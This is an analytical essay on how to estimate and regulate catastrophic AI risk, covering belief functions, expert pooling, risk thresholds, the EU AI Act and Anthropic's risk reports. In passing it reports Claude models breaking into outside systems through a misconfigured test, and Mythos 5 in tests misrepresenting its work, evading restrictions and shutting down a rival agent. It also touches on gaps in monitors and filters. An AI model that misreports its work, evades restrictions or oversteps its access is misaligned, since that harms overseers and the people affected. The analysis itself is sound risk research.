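The gambler knows that one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence for a star supports a figure of 1/6 for the chance of a star, which Lohn calls belief. Two sides are known to be blank, so at most four could have stars. Lohn calls this figure of 4/6 plausibility, meaning what remains after subtracting the evidence against a star. A gambler who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3, while one who gives each hidden side an even chance of a star would say 5/12, or about 42%.

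If the gambler could see every side, all three figures would be the same. The gap between belief and plausibility, here 1/2, therefore measures the gambler's ignorance. A gambler who would be ruined if a star came up should focus on the plausibility of 4/6, while one who can pay to see the hidden sides should focus on the gap.

### Reporting the strength of knowledge

Terje Aven, of the University of Stavanger, has argued for years that probability should not be part of the definition of risk. In *On risk defined as an event where the outcome is uncertain*, Aven and Renn (2009) defined risk as uncertainty about, and severity of, an activity's consequences for something people value. Under this definition, an activity can be risky even if nobody has good grounds for assigning probabilities to its consequences. In *On how to define, understand and describe risk*, Aven (2010) added that analysts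 who jump straight to probabilities can easily overlook important uncertainties.

In *A holistic framework for conceptualising and describing risk*, Aven (2010) still uses probabilities to describe risk. He takes a probability of 0.1 to mean that the assessor is as uncertain about the event as about drawing one particular ball from an urn of ten. Assessors can always produce such a number, however little they know, so Aven wants them to report the strength of their knowledge beside it.

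Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014), in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, give criteria for this. Knowledge is weak if any one of these conditions holds:

- the assumptions are strong simplifications
- data are missing or unreliable
- experts disagree
- nobody understands the phenomena well or has a model that predicts them

The knowledge behind an assessment is strong only if the assumptions are very reasonable, reliable data are plentiful, experts broadly agree and the models have proved accurate. Anything between weak and strong is medium.

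The assessor then varies each doubtful assumption to see how much the result changes. For example, if an analysis of a chemical plant assumes that leaking gas ignites at once, the assessor also calculates the expected deaths if it ignites after 30 seconds. An assumption is critical if it has weak support and changing it would greatly increase the estimated risk. In a model of AI misuse, the assessor might check the assumption that a developer's safeguards stop three-quarters of attackers.

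Rating the strength of the knowledge behind a probability can change a decision. In his slides *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, Aven calls food safe only if both the probabilities of harm are small enough and the knowledge behind them is strong enough. A regulator who applied this rule to AI could reject a developer's estimate of one in a million because it depended on an untested assumption about safeguards, and ask the developer to test that assumption. An aviation regulator might accept the same estimate for an aircraft part with a long record.

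The rule is less helpful for loss of control. Experts disagree about it and have no data on past cases, so every estimate is rated weak, and the rating can't help anyone choose between them. The criteria also don't settle whether a 1% risk with weak knowledge is worse than a 3% risk with strong knowledge. Aven seems to have written little about the dangers of AI. A 2025 article he co-wrote for the journal Risk Analysis treats AI as a tool for analysing risks.

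### Certainty for, certainty against, and ignorance

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants AI experts to give three numbers that add up to one: certainty in catastrophe (C), certainty in no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I), written [C, N, I]. For the die, with a star in place of catastrophe, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, and plausibility is C + I, which equals 1 − N.

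C and N need not add up to one because a lack of evidence for something is not evidence against it. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a man of murder. The jury then has 80% belief in the man's guilt. The other 20% is ignorance, not evidence of innocence, because the jury learns nothing from an unreliable witness.

To get a probability from a triplet, Lohn uses p = C ÷ (C + N). Two very different experts can then give the same probability:

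| Triplet | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 ÷ 1 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.001 ÷ 0.004 = 0.25 | 0.997 |

The first expert claims to know everything relevant, so more research would be pointless and a government considering the long delay should decide now. The second expert has almost no evidence either way. Research could change that expert's answer completely, so the government might prefer a short delay to allow time for research.

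The two probabilities match because Lohn's formula leaves ignorance out. If the second expert divided the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, that expert's probability would be 0.499. With so little evidence, the probability depends more on the convention for handling ignorance than on the evidence.

Triplets might also help to explain why the sceptical and concerned groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study began at 0.1% and 25%. A sceptic with the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and a worried expert with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would give those probabilities while having the same belief in catastrophe, because they would disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they didn't know. Lohn doesn't claim that this happened. The participants' stated reasons suggest that they also differed about the evidence for catastrophe, but nobody asked them for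 triplets, which would show whether they did.

He therefore recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. Both questions are sensible and easy to ask. His suggestion that high plausibility may motivate more aggressive policy is harder to accept, because someone who knows nothing about a subject has to give every claim about it a plausibility of 1, including the claim that AI will prevent a catastrophe.

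### Combining experts who disagree

A government usually hears from several experts. Suppose one gives [0.15, 0.85, 0] and another gives [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Lohn multiplies each part of the first triplet by each part of the second. The weight on both experts saying "catastrophe" is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and the weight on both saying "no catastrophe" is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The other two nonzero products, 0.12 and 0.17, pair one expert's "catastrophe" with the other's "no catastrophe", so the total conflict is 0.29.

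Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the remaining values by 0.71 so that they sum to one, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0], with belief and plausibility both at 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32. A government with a 10% break-even point would reject the delay under Dempster's rule but could not tell what to do under Yager's.

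The results also depend heavily on what the analyst does with the part of each opinion that is not certainty in catastrophe.

| Treatment of the two experts | Dempster: belief, plausibility | Yager: belief, plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| The rest is certainty in no catastrophe | 0.042, 0.042 | 0.03, 0.32 |
| The rest is ignorance | 0.32, 1 | 0.32, 1 |
| As in the first row, but each expert is only 30% reliable | 0.078, 0.58 | 0.076, 0.59 |

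In the last row, the analyst multiplies each expert's certainties by 0.3 and adds the remainder to ignorance. The two rules then give nearly the same result, but mainly because the analyst has assumed that the experts know little.

The combined probability of 4.2% is lower than either expert's estimate (15% and 20%). Bayes' theorem gives the same answer if both experts started at 50% and then found separate evidence, since each must have found strong evidence against catastrophe to reach such a low estimate. But if both had started at 1%, each would have found evidence for catastrophe, and Bayes' theorem would give 81%. The triplets don't include the experts' starting probabilities.

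Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. For people who have read the same articles, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling. With equal weights, this method takes the geometric mean of each part and rescales the results to add up to one. Combining the original pair of opinions this way gives about 17%, which is between the two. This seems a better choice for AI, where experts mostly know the same arguments and experiments.

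Dempster's rule can also give absurd results, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed with an example of two doctors and one patient. One doctor is 99% sure of meningitis, the other is 99% sure of concussion, and each gives a brain tumour the remaining 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis both allow, so Dempster's rule, which discards the conflict, makes it certain. Yager's rule gives the tumour a belief of 0.0001 and assigns the remaining 0.9999 to ignorance.

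Defenders of Dempster's rule can blame the inputs, because each doctor gave the other's diagnosis no chance. If each doctor had moved one percentage point from the favoured diagnosis to ignorance, belief in the tumour would have fallen from 100% to 1.5%. This supports their defence, but such sensitivity is a problem for anyone who has to use the rule, since few experts could say whether their ignorance was 0% or 1%.

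### Whether a probability distribution is enough

Many Bayesian statisticians think these alternatives are unnecessary, because a probability distribution can already express ignorance. Flage and colleagues sum up this position as "probability is perfect". Its supporters accept that people give imprecise answers, but would keep using probabilities and ask better questions.

A coin and an untested device illustrate their case. A Bayesian might give a 50% chance that the coin lands heads and a 50% chance that the device fails. For the coin, the distribution over possible chances of heads is narrow, as if the Bayesian had already seen 100 heads and 100 tails. For the device, every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Five heads in a row would raise the chance of another head only to 51%, while five failures in a row would raise the chance of another failure to 86%. The distributions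 include this difference in knowledge, which is lost when both are reduced to 50%.

The Bayesian could also express ignorance about the *order of magnitude* of the device's failure rate, by spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 in 10,000 up to 1. The chance that the device fails on the first trial is then 11%, not 50%. The choice between these two ways of spreading the probability would matter little after many trials, but nobody can run trials of an AI catastrophe.

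Flage and colleagues accept the Bayesian position when the person who assesses the risk also makes the decision. But politicians usually rely on someone else's assessment, and they need to know how much of it comes from data and how much from the assessor's assumptions. Flage and colleagues still recommend keeping exact probabilities when knowledge is poor, and adding a description of the knowledge behind them.

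Alternatives to a single probability are hard to interpret. An expert can compare a probability of 0.3 with a bet or an urn of coloured balls, but it is less clear what a belief of 0.3 in a belief function commits anyone to. Belief functions had a following in AI research in the 1980s, but the field has since largely gone back to Bayesian methods, according to the risk analyst Roger Cooke, cited by Flage and colleagues. Probabilities are also easier to use when setting priorities. In Paté-Cornell's example, a homeowner in an earthquake zone has to weigh the cost of a stronger house against the frequency and severity of earthquakes.

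Lohn concedes that experts will find belief and plausibility as hard to estimate as probability, and perhaps harder because they have had less practice. But he says that accuracy is not the main aim, and that the terms help people understand and communicate risk. For that purpose, his two questions are more useful than the rules for combining the answers. An expert who gave a distribution, listed its assumptions and answered both questions would tell a government almost everything that a triplet could.

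### Bounds on a probability

An assessor can give a lower and an upper limit instead of a single probability. In probability-bound analysis, the assessor uses ordinary probabilities where the data are adequate and intervals where they aren't, then calculates the lowest and highest results that the inputs allow. Unlike a Monte Carlo simulation, this doesn't require any assumption about which values in an interval are more likely.

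Suppose two systems monitor an AI agent, and each misses between 1% and 3% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, both miss between 0.01% and 0.09% of these actions. If nobody knows how their failures are related, the figure could be anywhere from 0 to 3%. A developer willing to tolerate 0.1% would approve the arrangement if they assumed independence, but without that assumption they would measure how often the systems fail together before deciding.

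Using bounds could also change a decision based on the bowtie model of loss of control. If losing control caused a catastrophe as large as the one in the delay example, the model's simulated interval would lie entirely above the 10% break-even point. Its bounds of 4% and 30% fall on either side of that point, so they would not settle the decision.

An expert who can't defend a probability of 0.3 may find it no easier to defend "between 0.2 and 0.5", because an interval requires two numbers instead of one. Flage and colleagues found that assessors needed a lot of training to think in intervals, and that many saw no benefit in it. They recommend intervals where the available knowledge already has that form. For example, experts might agree that an attack would succeed 12% of the time with a certain AI tool and 2% without it, but disagree about whether attackers will have the tool. An interval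 from 2% to 12% then states what they agree on.

### Options that work in many futures

Robust decision making starts from the options instead of the probabilities. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed it for long-term problems such as water supply, where planners can't agree on a forecast. Analysts calculate how each option would turn out in many possible futures, often thousands, and look for an option that does tolerably well in most of them. They then identify the futures in which that option fails and try to improve it.

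Here is a small invented example with three futures. The figures are total costs in trillions of dollars, including the benefits lost through delay.

| Option | AI is controllable | AI is dangerous, with early warnings | AI is dangerous, without warning | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0 | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Prepare to pause if warnings appear | 0.2 | 2 | 14 | 2 |
| Long delay now | 4 | 5 | 12 | 4 |

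Regret is the difference between an option's loss and that of the best option in the same future. If AI is dangerous and gives early warnings, "no delay" has a loss of 20 and preparing to pause has a loss of 2, so the regret for "no delay" is 18. Preparing to pause has the smallest maximum regret, and its loss is close to the best option's in every future. It does worst where danger comes without warning, so a government that chose it would have good reason to spend money on detecting danger earlier.

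Analysts can introduce probabilities at the end, when they are easier to use. If the middle future is impossible, preparing to pause has the lowest expected loss whenever the probability of dangerous AI without warning is between about 3% and 66%. Someone who puts that probability at 5% can therefore make the same choice as someone who puts it at 50%, although someone who puts it at 1% would prefer no delay.

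The method still depends on judgement, because somebody has to choose the futures and the options. Suppose an analyst adds a future in which the long delay costs $1,000 trillion and preparing to pause costs $2,000 trillion. The long delay then has the smallest maximum regret, even if the new future is almost impossible. Very large harms cause the same problem for expected losses. A government can limit the problem by asking which futures determine the result and whether anyone has a credible account of how they would come about.

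### Imagined disasters and insurance estimates

All these methods require a list of things that could go wrong. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to lengthen the list and quantify the risks on it. One team writes detailed stories of AI disasters that have not happened. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimates how often each kind of disaster would occur and how much it would cost. The organisers publish the story and the updated total, then repeat the process with a new story.

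American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise under a federal insurance programme, they had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The instructions specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. The insurers did not have to estimate the probability of the attack, which would be the harder estimate for AI.

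As an invented example, suppose that AI incidents of known kinds cost $200 million a year. The writers then imagine two disasters. The underwriters estimate that the first would happen once in 100 years and cost $10 billion, and that the second would happen once in 1,000 years and cost $500 billion. These add $100 million and $500 million to the expected annual cost, bringing it to $800 million. An analyst who relied on past incidents, and had only a 20% chance of thinking of each disaster unaided, would on average arrive at $320 million.

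Carpenter and colleagues call the difference the bias of the analyst who does not speculate, but they measure it against the underwriters' estimates, not the true total. If the underwriters had overestimated the frequency of both disasters tenfold, the true total would be $260 million, and that analyst would be much closer to it. The mathematical model assumes that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero, which is doubtful for events that nobody has seen.

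Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to keep the writers' fears from inflating the numbers, since underwriters who didn't write a frightening story should find it easier to call it very unlikely. A detailed story helps underwriters estimate losses, but its probability is harder to judge. The probability of a bomb at one street corner at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday is almost zero, so the underwriters have to decide how wide a class of similar attacks to consider and estimate how often attacks in that class occur.

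Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that disasters may trigger one another, which their model excludes, and that writers may keep imagining variations on familiar events. Attackers could learn from published stories, and a misaligned AI system might avoid the actions people had foreseen and choose others, so the paper suggests keeping some stories private.

Nobody seems to have tried the full procedure on AI yet. Its most immediate use may be finding precautions, because a detailed story can show where somebody could have prevented the disaster. In the paper's example, an attacker makes a nerve agent with the help of an AI model and releases it on the New York subway. A government that read the story might arrange for AI companies to report suspicious requests and for security agencies to check laboratories after a report. It could judge whether those measures were affordable before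 the underwriters had agreed on a probability.

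## From an estimate to a decision on what risk is acceptable

A government that has an estimate of a risk, in whatever form, still has to decide whether to accept the risk. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power set numerical limits on risk before they see the estimate. AI developers have mostly set limits on what a model can do, rather than on risk. The two approaches can lead to different decisions about the same model.

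### Numerical limits in other industries

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) collected examples of such limits in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In American aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. For a type of aircraft that flies 10 million hours a year, that allows one such failure per century. This limit is a design requirement, unlike the accident rate that Price suggested as a target for AI.

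British nuclear regulators consider a plant unacceptable if its chance of killing a member of the public is above 1 in 10,000 a year, and broadly acceptable if the chance is below 1 in a million a year. Between these limits, the operator has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means paying for further safety measures until their cost is grossly disproportionate to their benefit.

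For example, suppose a plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death each year, which is 0.01 expected deaths a year. A new filter would halve that risk for 40 years, preventing 0.2 expected deaths. If officials value preventing a death at £2 million, the filter is worth £400,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject a filter that cost £1 million, but ALARP would probably require it, because a cost of 2.5 times the benefit is not obviously grossly disproportionate. The operator could refuse a filter that cost £40 million, which is 100 times the benefit. Critics complain that the principle is vague and can make companies too cautious.

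Limits on risk vary greatly from place to place. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the frequency becomes unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, and at 1 in a billion a year under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. Some of this difference may be due to scope, because a limit that covers fewer kinds of accident should be stricter. For example, American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, close to the old total of 90. But a difference in scope would have to be very large to explain the factor of 100,000 between the British and Swiss limits.

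Most regulators seem to have copied their risk limits from other industries or countries. Some looked at the risks people accept in ordinary activities such as driving, and only a few did a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Maritime regulators adopted aviation's ratio of risk to benefit, measuring benefit by company revenue. Koessler and her co-authors doubt this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

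Regulators also impose requirements that do not depend on a calculated probability. As Touzet and colleagues explain, a nuclear operator has to show that the reactor would survive a list of accidents, such as a sudden break in a coolant pipe, even if a safety system failed at the same time. An aircraft must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. Bank supervisors test whether a bank would survive a specified recession without asking how likely the recession is. A fixed requirement gives some protection if the probability calculation is wrong, and the calculation can reveal dangerous combinations of failures that nobody put on the list.

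How much weight to give a risk calculation relative to fixed requirements depends on whether anyone can check the calculation. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, does not use probabilistic assessments for certification because inspectors cannot verify them. It accepts only evidence from observations, measurements and tests. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk are at least as hard to verify, which is a good reason to give fixed requirements more weight for AI than for aircraft.

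One such requirement might be that an agent in a test meant to be isolated has no internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which a misconfigured test gave its Claude models internet access and the models broke into outside systems. An inspector could have checked for the connection without estimating how a model would use it. Requirements for the model's own behaviour are much harder to verify, because developers cannot trace that behaviour to parts they designed.

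### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold resembles hazard-based regulation of chemicals because both depend on what the source of harm can do. For example, one of OpenAI's thresholds concerns AI that improves AI. A model crosses it if it makes a generation of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

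Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the published safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted mainly from other industries. No developer had stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity, and none had shown that its safeguards would keep risk below a stated limit. xAI mentioned more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from misuse. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These figures give a severity but no probability, so they do not set a limit on risk.

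Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. SaferAI staff wrote the study, and its criteria reward the kind of modelling SaferAI promotes. The scores also cover written commitments, not what the companies do in practice. The absence of any stated probability is a more solid finding than the scores because it does not depend on how the criteria were weighted.

Capability thresholds have several advantages. A developer can test a model before releasing it, when there is still time to add safeguards. The results are much less uncertain than an estimate of harm, partly because testers do not have to know how many terrorists or criminals will try to use the model. If the threshold is low enough, a developer can act before anyone is hurt.

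The main disadvantage of capability thresholds, raised by SaferAI's modellers, is that capability alone does not show how large the risk is, with or without safeguards. A threshold for hacking and another for biology may allow very different levels of risk, so the developer may spend too much on reducing the smaller one. A threshold may also be stricter than necessary if few attackers can get the model or society's defences are good. And a documented safeguard may not be working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on chats with Anthropic's contractors. Anthropic later raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

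If a classifier stops 90% of the dangerous requests it checks but checks only 80% of them, it stops 72% overall. If attackers know which route has no classifier and can use it, the classifier may stop none.

Koessler and colleagues propose that developers use a risk threshold to help choose their capability thresholds. Developers would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model how capabilities could lead to harm, and finally work out which capabilities would push the risk above that limit and which safeguards would bring it back below.

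In an invented example, officials decide that an AI model may add no more than 1 in 1,000 to the annual chance of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people. Assessors expect five groups a year to try to use the model for such an attack.

| Model | Increase in each group's chance of success | Added risk per year without safeguards | Added risk if safeguards stop 90% of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
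| A | 0.01 percentage points | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| B | 0.1 percentage points | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 |
| C | 1 percentage point | 1 in 20 | 1 in 200 |

The developer can release model A without safeguards and model B with them. Model C needs safeguards that stop 98% of groups. The first capability threshold therefore belongs at the test score that corresponds to an increase of 0.02 percentage points, and the second, which requires stronger safeguards, belongs at the score for 0.2 points. To find those scores, the developer would need a way to convert test results into uplift. SaferAI asked experts to do this for cyber attacks.

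If 50 groups tried instead of five, every risk in the table would be about ten times as high, and model B would exceed the limit even with safeguards. The calculation shows the developer that whether a model stays within the limit can depend on the number of groups, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about that number. Koessler and her co-authors therefore want risk thresholds only to inform decisions, not determine them, until risk estimates improve.

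They also think that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But a fixed limit also gives the company a stronger incentive to produce a low estimate. One remedy is to have different assessors estimate different steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that nobody can easily steer the total estimate.

A limit also needs a baseline. If it applies only to the risk a model adds beyond that of existing models, ten developers with equally capable models can each claim to add almost no risk, however large the total is. Stelling and her co-authors found that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies allowed some comparison with competitors, so this is a practical problem. A limit on added risk is reasonable for judging one release, but someone also has to limit the total risk.

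### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that people can interpret "probability", "severity" and "combination" in different ways, and that the EU has not specified how to calculate risk.

The probability of harm depends on whether one counts a single conversation or a year of them. Suppose a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of harming someone in any one conversation. If it has ten million independent conversations in a year, the expected number of harms is ten and the chance of at least one is 99.995%. The company could report a probability of 0.0001% and a regulator could report near certainty, and both would be correct. The expected number is more useful than either figure because it reflects how much the chatbot is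 used. With 100 million conversations it would rise to 100, whereas the chance of at least one harm is already so close to 100% that it could hardly rise.

Anthropic's search for incidents illustrates the same problem with real data. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. Its later scan covered about 481 million transcripts, including many from other kinds of work, and found four, or one in 120 million. The second rate is much lower mainly because in so many of the transcripts such an incident was unlikely or impossible, so neither rate would mean much without a description of the transcripts.

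A lack of data also lets companies choose a convenient figure. If a company tests 1,000 conversations and finds no harm, it could report a probability of zero. But the same result is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a rate of up to 0.3%, or up to 30,000 harms in ten million conversations. A company that reports zero whenever it has seen no harm benefits from testing less. Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of manipulation "risk hacking". The Act leaves room for it by letting companies judge whether some systems in its high-risk areas pose a significant risk. The paper recommends requiring estimates under several interpretations, which would at least expose a figure that depends on one convenient choice.

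Severity is hard to express in a common unit because the Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety. The European Commission has said it could not put a monetary value on the effects on these rights. Courts sometimes do, and one ordered the Commission to pay a person €400 for unlawfully transferring their data abroad. Gasiola and her co-authors suggest ranking harms by severity where a monetary value makes no sense. A ranking is enough to decide which harm to examine first, but not whether one severe harm outweighs a thousand mild ones.

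They also argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" combination, in which regulators consider probability only after deciding that the harm is serious enough. For instance, the Act prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, and doesn't require anyone to calculate how likely harm is. This resembles the fixed requirements in aviation. The drawback is that regulators may never look at small harms that affect millions of people, such as the effect of each social media post on a user's mood.

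The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Officials can measure training compute early, but it is an even less direct indicator of risk than capability. Developers of these models can show compliance by following the EU's Code of Practice, which requires them to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The Code allows the estimate to be qualitative, such as "moderate", so a developer can meet this requirement without calculating or publishing a probability. The Code also requires risk tiers based on capabilities, to which developers may add risk estimates.

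California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Like xAI's and OpenAI's figures, these numbers specify a severity but not an acceptable probability. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and her co-authors note that what counts as a violation is unclear. A vague framework is harder to break, so the law may discourage developers from committing to a number.

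### "Very low" and "low" in Anthropic's risk reports

Of the companies discussed here, Anthropic has published the most detailed series of risk ratings. They concern misalignment, in which a model pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misalignment would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same rating.

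Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, supported a "very low" risk rating by comparing the model with Claude Fable 5, which already had that rating. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic added that the risk was higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview. On 14 August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low".

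The July card assessed Opus 5, while the August report mainly assessed Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, so the change from July to August does not mean that Anthropic discovered a new danger in those three weeks. It is better to compare the August report with the previous Risk Report, from February, which also rated the risk "very low", although Anthropic's models had changed in the meantime.

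ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, a Japanese trade press article, attributes the higher rating to behaviour in tests. Mythos 5 gave misleading impressions of the quality of its work and tried to get around restrictions. When several agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, it shut down a rival agent. Anthropic designed these tests to bring out dangerous tendencies, so the results show what the model can do under pressure but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. They are evidence about the hazard, but an assessor would still need to estimate exposure and the chance that safeguards fail.

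Anthropic supports the August rating with eight claims, which it also expresses in words. One claim is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally, and so far undetected, is "very unlikely". Four arguments support it:

| Basis of the argument | Conclusion about undetected misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
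| The training used for these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| Tests of these models' alignment | Unlikely |

The wording leaves a wide range of probabilities open. If "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, a reader who starts from an even chance and treats the four arguments as independent evidence would put the probability of undetected misalignment at about 2%. But the arguments may share a weakness, such as the assumption that Anthropic's tests would have detected misalignment in earlier models. If all four relied on the same evidence, they would be no better than one, and the probability would be about 20%. Either figure could be called "very unlikely" in conversation, but the second is about ten times the first.

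The numbers Anthropic publishes alongside its ratings, such as test scores and incident counts, describe the evidence, not the probability of a catastrophe. For its February conclusion about the risk from automated research, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, because models had reached the top of most of its relevant tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. Even if all 16 had given the same answer, up to 17% of similar staff might have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level. A larger survey would reduce that uncertainty but would not correct for any blind spots the company's staff shared.

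METR was more favourable about misalignment. In its review of the February report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. An outside reviewer's agreement has some value, but METR used the same words as the report, so readers cannot tell what probability either organisation had in mind.

The data are so poor that Anthropic may be right not to give a precise probability. A wide band, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 a year", would avoid false precision and still allow a comparison with limits in other industries. It would also help to know which rating would stop a release. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, describes the company's current safety policy as one that is based on flexibility and strong arguments and that Anthropic can change at any time. Unless the company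 decides in advance what it would do at "moderate", a higher rating might not change any decision.

### Who decides, who gains and who bears the risk

Paté-Cornell wants analysts to keep facts separate from preferences. In her view, the analyst should describe what may happen and how likely it is, and the decision maker should supply the values, such as how much extra weight to give to extreme losses. The Red Book committee distinguished risk assessment from risk management for similar reasons. If an analyst inflates a probability to be cautious and doesn't say so, a government that adds its own safety margin will be more cautious than it intends.

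Gasiola et al. call the choice of method "political in nature". Reporting the top of a confidence interval rather than the bottom favours the people who might be harmed over the company. The assessor also has to choose a baseline, a period and a list of harms before calculating anything. For example, Koessler et al. suggest that a limit might cover harm to users and harm from attackers but exclude harm to workers whom AI replaces. Excluding those workers may be a sensible way to keep the calculation manageable, but they might object to being left out.

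These positions are largely compatible. Paté-Cornell could reply that an analyst should report the whole range and let the government decide how cautious to be. She could also treat the list of harms as a preference for the government to state before the analysis begins. Her separation is still useful in that case, because the number of attacks that succeed does not depend on anyone's politics. It fails when the same company chooses the harms, estimates the probabilities and decides what risk is acceptable, because nobody outside the company can tell its findings from its preferences.

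The people who profit from an AI model are not always the people it endangers. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in November 2026 at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. A statement published the day before the share sale drew attention to the severe risks of Anthropic's work, and more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, had signed it by 24 November. Hiscott and Hendrycks are not neutral observers, because the Center for AI Safety, which publishes their newsletter, led the statement.

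A company's interests can differ from the public's. Suppose a company of the same value could earn $500 million a year by releasing a model, but the release would bring a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of an accident that kills a million people. If a government values preventing each death at $10 million, the accident would cost $10 trillion, so the expected cost is $1 billion a year. The shareholders, however, can lose at most the company's $1.5 trillion value, so their expected loss is at most $150 million a year. The release is profitable for them but a net loss of $500 million a year for society as a whole, unless users gain at least that much beyond what they pay.

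Users may well gain that much. AI could speed up medical research, and people in danger from a model may also benefit from it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi discusses the August Risk Report's section on the benefits of Anthropic operating at the frontier, and credits the company with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. Benefits belong in a decision about acceptable risk, but a company that needs a favourable answer is badly placed to weigh them for the public.

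A total also doesn't show whether the risk is fairly distributed. Many regulators therefore limit the risk to any one individual as well as the risk of accidents that kill many people. American oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. A nuclear regulator can count the people who live near a plant, but a cyber attack or an epidemic could reach people in countries that have no influence over the AI developer.

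Touzet and her co-authors outline an arrangement in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the model, and regulators compare the result with a limit set in advance. Current reviews fall short of this. METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the publication review. METR expects different terms in future. Better access would help auditors check the estimate, but a regulator would still have to set the limit. Koessler and her co-authors think regulators have the most legitimacy to set it and should start before the estimates are reliable, because agreeing on how much risk to accept will also take time.
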